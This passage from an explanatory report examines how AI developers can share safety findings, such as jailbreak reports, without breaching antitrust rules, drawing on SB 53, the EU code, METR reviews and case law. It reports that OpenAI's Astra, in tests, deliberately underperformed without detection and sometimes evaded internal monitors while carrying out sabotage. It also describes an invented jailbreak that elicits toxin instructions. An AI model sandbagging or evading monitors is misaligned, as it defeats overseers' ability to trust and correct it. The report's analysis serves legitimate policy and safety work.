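Each review therefore cost Anthropic five cents. If a typical transcript was 20,000 tokens long, and Anthropic sold the model that read it for $8 per million input tokens, a customer would have paid 16 cents for the same reading. Although only the $460,000 was private, the rival could conclude that Anthropic's costs were about a third of its list price and that Anthropic had plenty of room to offer discounts. The reviewer should therefore cross out what is already public and ask what a rival could work out by combining the rest with the published record.

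### Facts that are only partly public

The contents of a free report are hardly private just because it is 186 pages long. It is less clear whether facts that a rival could discover only by spending money count as public, because under the European Commission's guidelines, information remains private if it costs enough to obtain.

For example, a filter on a released model might fail once in every million requests. To measure this, an outsider might send 10 million requests, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the test would cost:

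10,000 × $8 + 5,000 × $40 = $280,000

OpenAI could afford the test, but most customers would not pay for it to check one failure rate. A developer that privately told OpenAI the rate could not safely argue that the rate was public just because anyone was allowed to run the test.

Public documents also change. OpenAI added results from updated alignment tests to its Astra system card on 22 September and an appendix about always-on agents called "dots" on 29 September, according to the card's changelog (OpenAI, 2026). An engineer who discussed the dots with a competitor on 28 September could not rely on the appendix as prior publication. A company that keeps a record of its public baseline should therefore date every entry.

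### A week before publication

Information remains private until the company publishes it, even if publication is scheduled. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than Fable 5's launch prices of $10 and $50. If Anthropic had told a rival the new price on 2 November, the rival could have prepared its own price cut or warned its sales staff a week before any customer knew.

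Draft system cards create the same problem less obviously. If a developer wants a competitor to check a passage about a flaw that affects both companies' models, it should send only that passage, because the rest of the card contains test scores for a model that isn't on sale yet.

### How a company reads its own numbers

Two companies can exchange private information by discussing what a published chart means. For example, METR's November assessment of Anthropic's progress estimated that the company's scores on a general index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

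METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case they may be better in practice than their scores suggest. If an Anthropic researcher privately told OpenAI which explanation the company believed, OpenAI would have a much better idea of how strong a competitor it faced, even though every number in the conversation was already public.

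This problem is hard to avoid because engineers naturally explain their results. The safest course is to discuss how to run a test and leave out what can be inferred about the company's position from its own scores.

### When publication is itself a signal

A public safety notice can also reveal a company's plans. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI published an update on its preparations for a model with strong hacking skills. It also announced that it planned to release Astra soon and that a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity features first, so competitors learned roughly when to expect a stronger product.

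Customers learned this too and could decide whether to wait for Astra, a benefit a private warning would not have given them. Security teams also learned from the notice what kind of model was coming. Antitrust enforcers are therefore much less likely to object to the notice than to a private message with the same content.

Publication isn't a complete defense, since the Valassis case over coupon prices rested on remarks the company's chief executive made publicly. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it announced that it would delay its next model if its rivals did the same. Private conversations about an ordinary notice can also create risk. For example, if OpenAI's notice says only "soon" and a competitor privately asks for a date, the answer would reveal information that wasn't published.

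### What the law requires companies to publish

Three sets of rules now guarantee a minimum baseline:

| Rules | What developers must publish | What they may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | All frontier developers: a report on each new frontier model, with its release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers only: a safety framework, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
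| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and related disclosures, broadly similar to California's | Trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, among other things |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of the safety framework and of reports on models, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

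California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. None of the three requires a company to publish its safety budget, its customers or the share of its chips in use.

SB 53 also requires developers to keep the complete version for five years and to explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting. These explanations help outsiders judge how much is missing, but they can also inform rivals. For example, a note that a company has removed a trade secret about a new monitoring method reveals that the company has such a method.

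The grounds for redaction don't match the antitrust test. A developer may withhold a flaw in its monitoring to keep attackers from using it, even though the flaw would reveal nothing about its prices or plans. The EU's exception for sensitive commercial information comes closest to the antitrust category, but it only permits a company to omit such information from a public document and doesn't make sharing it with a rival lawful.

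METR's agreements with developers go further than these laws by letting it say whether missing evidence affected its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its November assessment of Anthropic, however, most of the best evidence was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

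### When the missing material matters most

Facts a company leaves out can change an expert's view of how safe its models are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, using Anthropic's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

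Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted parts of it, but it did neither. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and did not have the employee-like access that other METR staff had at the company that autumn, so they could have missed further weaknesses or facts that would have reassured them.

The withheld examples could help other developers, which also rely on AI systems to monitor their models. OpenAI has reported a related problem. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Each company could learn from the exact cases in which the other's monitors failed.

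Such an exchange would carry fairly little antitrust risk, because examples of sabotage that monitors missed don't reveal launch dates or prices. They would still have some commercial content, because OpenAI now runs similar monitoring on customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools, so a weakness in its internal monitors may also be a weakness in its product. The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by sending the examples only to the engineers who repair the monitors and leaving out how often each monitor fails. The examples would also need strong security, since an attacker could use them.

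The evidence behind METR's November assessment is harder to share. METR had looked at internal data on training compute and headcount, as well as benchmarks and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", Brinsa reports.

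An independent evaluator is a better recipient for that evidence than a competitor, even though the public then has to trust the evaluator. A company could share the monitoring failures with both. It can't decide what to share just by looking at the redactions in its public report, because they cover both kinds of information. For example, Anthropic also redacted an incident from the August report. The Next Web wanted more details, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed a business secret, a security risk or a warning that other developers could use.

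## Can the technical part of a safety file be separated from the commercial part?

The technical part can usually be separated from the commercial part, but someone has to edit each file. A list of approved "technical" subjects isn't enough, because a fact that is harmless in one message can reveal a launch plan in another. A few warnings can't be split because the safety information is itself commercially sensitive.

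### The argument against a clean boundary

The case for giving up on the distinction runs as follows:

1. Frontier developers compete on the capability and safety of their models.
2. Technical facts reveal how capable and how safe a model is.
3. Every technical fact is therefore commercially revealing, and rivals can't safely share any of them.

The claim about competition is true of features that customers compare, such as resistance to hidden instructions, but much less true of the format a developer uses to record jailbreaks, which customers never see.

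The claim about technical facts is also only partly true. A model's cyber score can reveal a good deal about its ability, but many facts in a safety file concern an attacker's method or a flaw in software that several companies use. Even a jailbreak reveals little about the sender's model, because every developer already assumes that its rivals' models can be jailbroken. Suppose developer B is 99 percent sure that developer A's model has an unrepaired jailbreak, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that A will launch its next model in April. If A confirms both, B becomes certain of both, but only the news about April gives B a reason to change its plans.

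The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true, because a fact can be commercially relevant without showing how a company will compete. The European Commission treats an exchange of sensitive information as a restriction by object when the exchange can remove uncertainty about the "timing, extent and details" of changes in the participants' conduct. Many technical facts do not reduce that uncertainty.

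Enforcers have also separated restricted from permitted information on a single subject. ICLE gives the example of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's proposed settlement restricts the use of competitors' private data, such as rents in signed leases, discounts and occupancy forecasts. Landlords may still use their own data and asking rents that anyone can see on a listings website.

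The European Commission makes a similar distinction within technical subjects. It generally considers it harmless to discuss a piece of equipment's characteristics and suitability, but not a particular company's plans to adopt it. By that reasoning, two developers could compare how well a program detects hidden instructions, as long as neither mentions when it will install the program. The Commission also separated harmless topics from unlawful ones in the German carmakers' technical cooperation on AdBlue.

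The sceptics are right that nobody can permanently sort facts into technical and commercial, since what a fact reveals depends on what the recipient already knows. The Commission warns that further exchanges are more of a problem in a transparent market, where there is already less uncertainty to keep companies competing. Frontier developers publish so much that one small private detail may resolve a rival's only remaining uncertainty.

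### One file, five items

Suppose that on 3 March, A sends B this invented report:

> A hospital testing Heron-2 found that the attached prompt gets the model to explain how to make a toxin. Heron-2 scored 71 percent on the shared biology test. Our fix will be ready on 14 April.

If A had sent each item by itself, B would have learned very little:

| Item | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|
| The jailbreak prompt | A flaw that B's models may share |
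| The codename Heron-2 | That A has a project with this name |
| The score of 71 percent | That some model, perhaps an old one, has reached this level |
| The customer's sector | That A serves hospitals, which B already knew |
| The patch date | That A will repair something on 14 April, as it does most weeks |

Together, the items show that A has an unreleased model, that hospitals are trying it and that it will probably go on sale soon after 14 April. If A's current product scores 58 percent on the same test, B can also estimate roughly how much stronger the new one is. B could spend March offering hospitals discounts for signing long contracts, before A's new model goes on sale.

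The effect is easy to count. Imagine that B had thought A might aim its next model at any of eight industries and launch it in any of the next six months:

8 × 6 = 48 possible plans

The customer's sector alone would rule out none of them, because A already serves all eight industries. Nor would the patch date, because A issues repairs all the time. But the whole report points to hospitals, in April or May:

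1 × 2 = 2 possible plans

A reviewer has to apply the earlier two-step test to the whole message, because all five items could pass separately and still reveal the plan together.

The codename is meaningless by itself, but it makes the other facts much more sensitive because it ties them to one product. It can also connect messages from different teams. If A's biology testers mention Heron-2's score in February and its security team mentions the patch date in March, B can link the two even though neither team knew what the other had sent. A therefore needs a single record of everything it has told B, and reviewers should check each new message against it.

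### The same sender, month after month

A series of reports can reveal a company's launch plans even if each report is harmless on its own. Suppose company A usually reports three jailbreaks a month. In January it reports 11 because its testers have just started on a new model, which it launches nine weeks later. The same happens in May, and A launches another model in July. When A reports 11 jailbreaks again in September, its competitor B can expect a launch in November, although no report has mentioned a new model, a score or a date.

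A could hide the pattern by evening out the flow. From January to April it finds 20 jailbreaks:

11 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 20

A could therefore send five findings a month. But six of January's findings would then wait until February or March, while B's models might have the same flaws. A should send the dangerous findings immediately and delay only the minor ones, although this would hide the pattern less well.

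### What each edit costs

A can edit the Heron-2 report in five ways, and each makes it less useful to B's safety team:

| Edit | The edited report | What B's safety team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Contains only the prompt | Any sign of how capable a model must be for the prompt to matter |
| Delay | Arrives after Heron-2 goes on sale | At least six weeks in which to fix its own models |
| Round into bands | Gives a score "above 50 percent" and a fix "by summer" | The ability to tell whether its own model, which scores 55 percent, is at risk |
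| Pool | Comes from the Frontier Model Forum and combines several members' findings | The details of this case, and a sender it can question |
| Replace names | Refers to "Model X" and "a customer" | Very little |

Replacing names is easy, but it doesn't protect A much. If A calls the model "Model X" in every message, B can connect the facts as easily as it could with "Heron-2". If A uses a different name each time, B can't connect them by name, but B's safety team also can't tell whether two reports describe one faulty model or two.

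Pooling works better for statistics than for warnings such as jailbreak prompts. The European Commission says that companies comparing their performance generally don't need one another's individual figures, because an anonymous industry ranking would serve the same purpose. The Forum could likewise average six developers' failure rates. Jailbreak prompts can't be averaged, but the Forum could put them in one collection without naming the senders, which would hide where each prompt came from and leave it just as useful for testing.

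The worst edit A could make would be to send a false score to disguise its progress. B's safety team could misjudge the danger, and the European Commission considers that incorrect or misleading information can still influence how competitors behave.

Delay causes the clearest conflict between safety and competition. Suppose attackers try the toxin prompt on B's model 10 times in the first week and twice as often each week after that. B needs one week to install a fix. If A warns B at the start, attackers make 10 attempts before the fix is ready. If A waits four weeks, they make:

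10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 310

A four-week delay therefore allows 300 more attempts. Real attacks wouldn't keep doubling for long, but a warning is generally most useful while few attackers know the method. The sender's plans are also likely to be current at that point. Felstead argues that many risks from frontier models require real-time sharing, as cyber threats do.

A can avoid most of this conflict by sending B the prompt on 3 March and waiting until Heron-2 is on sale to discuss the score, instead of delaying the whole report. B may never need to see the rest of the report.

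### Purpose and the need to know

Lists of permitted content tend to go out of date. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, Alex Reinauer argues that the US agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats doesn't deal adequately with jailbreaks. A rule based on purpose would avoid this problem because it could cover any information that companies share to make their models safer.

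Safety is a very broad purpose. Reinauer wants a safe harbor that also covers hallucinations, the false statements that models generate. Hallucinations can be dangerous, but accuracy is also one of the main things customers pay for. Two developers that compared hallucination rates every month would be exchanging information about product quality, even if they called it safety information.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits what information can be shared and how it can be used, but one of its nine permitted uses is generating synthetic training data to correct known safety gaps. A recipient may therefore use a rival's information to change its own product, and the sender still has to decide what to leave out.

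A *need-to-know test* turns the purpose into a question about each detail: would the recipient's safety team act differently without it? For the Heron-2 report, the answers are:

- **Jailbreak prompt:** yes, because B can't test its own models without it.
- **Codename:** no.
- **Score:** only if B needs it to judge which models are at risk. If the prompt also works on A's current public model, A can mention that instead.
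- **Customer's sector:** no, although B should know if the attack relies on medical language. A can describe the prompt without describing the customer.
- **Patch date:** no, but B does need to know when A will publish the method.

If A publishes every flaw after 90 days, the report could become:

> The attached prompt is disguised as a question about antidotes and gets models to explain how to make a toxin. It works on our current public model. We will publish the method on 1 June.

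B's engineers can do as much with this version as with the original. They may even find it easier to use. The Forum warns that sharing too much burdens recipients with "low-value noise".

The European Commission similarly advises companies to limit an exchange to what its purpose requires. This advice applies even to safety data that EU rules encourage companies to share so they can avoid repeating animal tests. Companies sharing such data must not add technical information that goes beyond those rules. In the United States, Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel whom Reinauer quotes, would deny a safe harbor to companies that exchange sensitive information "unnecessary to the collaboration".

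The result of the test depends on who applies it. A doesn't know how B's systems work, so it may delete something that B needs. B's engineers may ask for everything, since almost any detail might turn out to be useful. A reasonable procedure is for A to send the short version and let B's safety team ask for more, as long as the team explains how it would use the answer. A reviewer at A can then judge a specific request, and both companies have a record of why A shared the extra detail.

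Some details are both commercially sensitive and necessary for safety. Suppose the toxin prompt is harmless on every public model because none of them is capable enough in biology, and only Heron-2 gives a useful answer. B needs to know that models become dangerous when they score around 70 percent on the shared test, because its own next model may soon reach that level. But A can hardly explain this without revealing that it already has a model that scores that high.

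A could ask a government testing body to warn all developers about models that score above 70 percent, but with so few developers at the frontier, B might still guess who had found the problem. A could instead send the warning to a *clean team*, a small group at B that has no role in the company's commercial operations and must keep the information confidential. The European Commission recommends such teams, but in AI safety, the people who can act on the warning may also decide when B's next model is safe to launch. If B keeps them off the clean team, the warning may not reach anyone who can stop a dangerous release.

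One of the Commission's examples, about makers of essential medical products that often run short, suggests how to limit the damage. If the makers absolutely need to exchange more than combined figures, they must share only what is indispensable, document it and stop when the shortage is no longer an urgent threat. A and B could similarly end their discussion of Heron-2 once both had a fix. B would still know about the model but would not receive monthly updates.

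### Good motives and *Professional Engineers*

A company's purpose can help it decide what to share, but it can't excuse harm to competition. The main authority is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which concerned engineers who refused to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society's code of ethics required an engineer to withdraw from the job if the client insisted on comparing prices first.

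The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The trial court did not decide whether competition had actually led to unsafe work, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". AI models would fit easily on that list. If A told B its launch date and B responded by competing less, A could not defend itself by proving that B had used the extra time for safety tests.

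One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel also saw a practical reason for this rule. If agencies could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, they might face pressure to weigh many other social goals too, and they have no special expertise in doing so.

However, the engineers' safety argument differs from the argument for sharing a jailbreak. The Court pointed out that the ban on discussing fees could serve its purpose only if it kept fees up, so the supposed safety benefit came from weaker competition. Sharing the toxin prompt protects people even if B competes just as hard afterward, because B's engineers only have to repair a filter. A reviewer can ask whether any item's safety benefit depends on the recipient competing less. It does when A shares a launch date in the hope that B will slow down.

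The decision also limits the role of purpose. Under the rule of reason, courts may consider why companies adopted a restraint, but only to judge its effect on competition. Only Congress could create an exception for safety itself, and the exclusive-purpose rule in the 2026 AI bill would do so.

The Court illustrated the rule of reason with *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case from 1711 about the sale of a bakery. The seller's promise not to compete with the buyer was lawful because it helped make the business worth buying, lasted for a limited time and covered only the area where the bakery had operated. A promise never to bake bread anywhere in England would have gone far beyond what the sale required. Similarly, A's wish to prevent poisonings is a good reason to send B the prompt, but not to mention which hospital is testing Heron-2.
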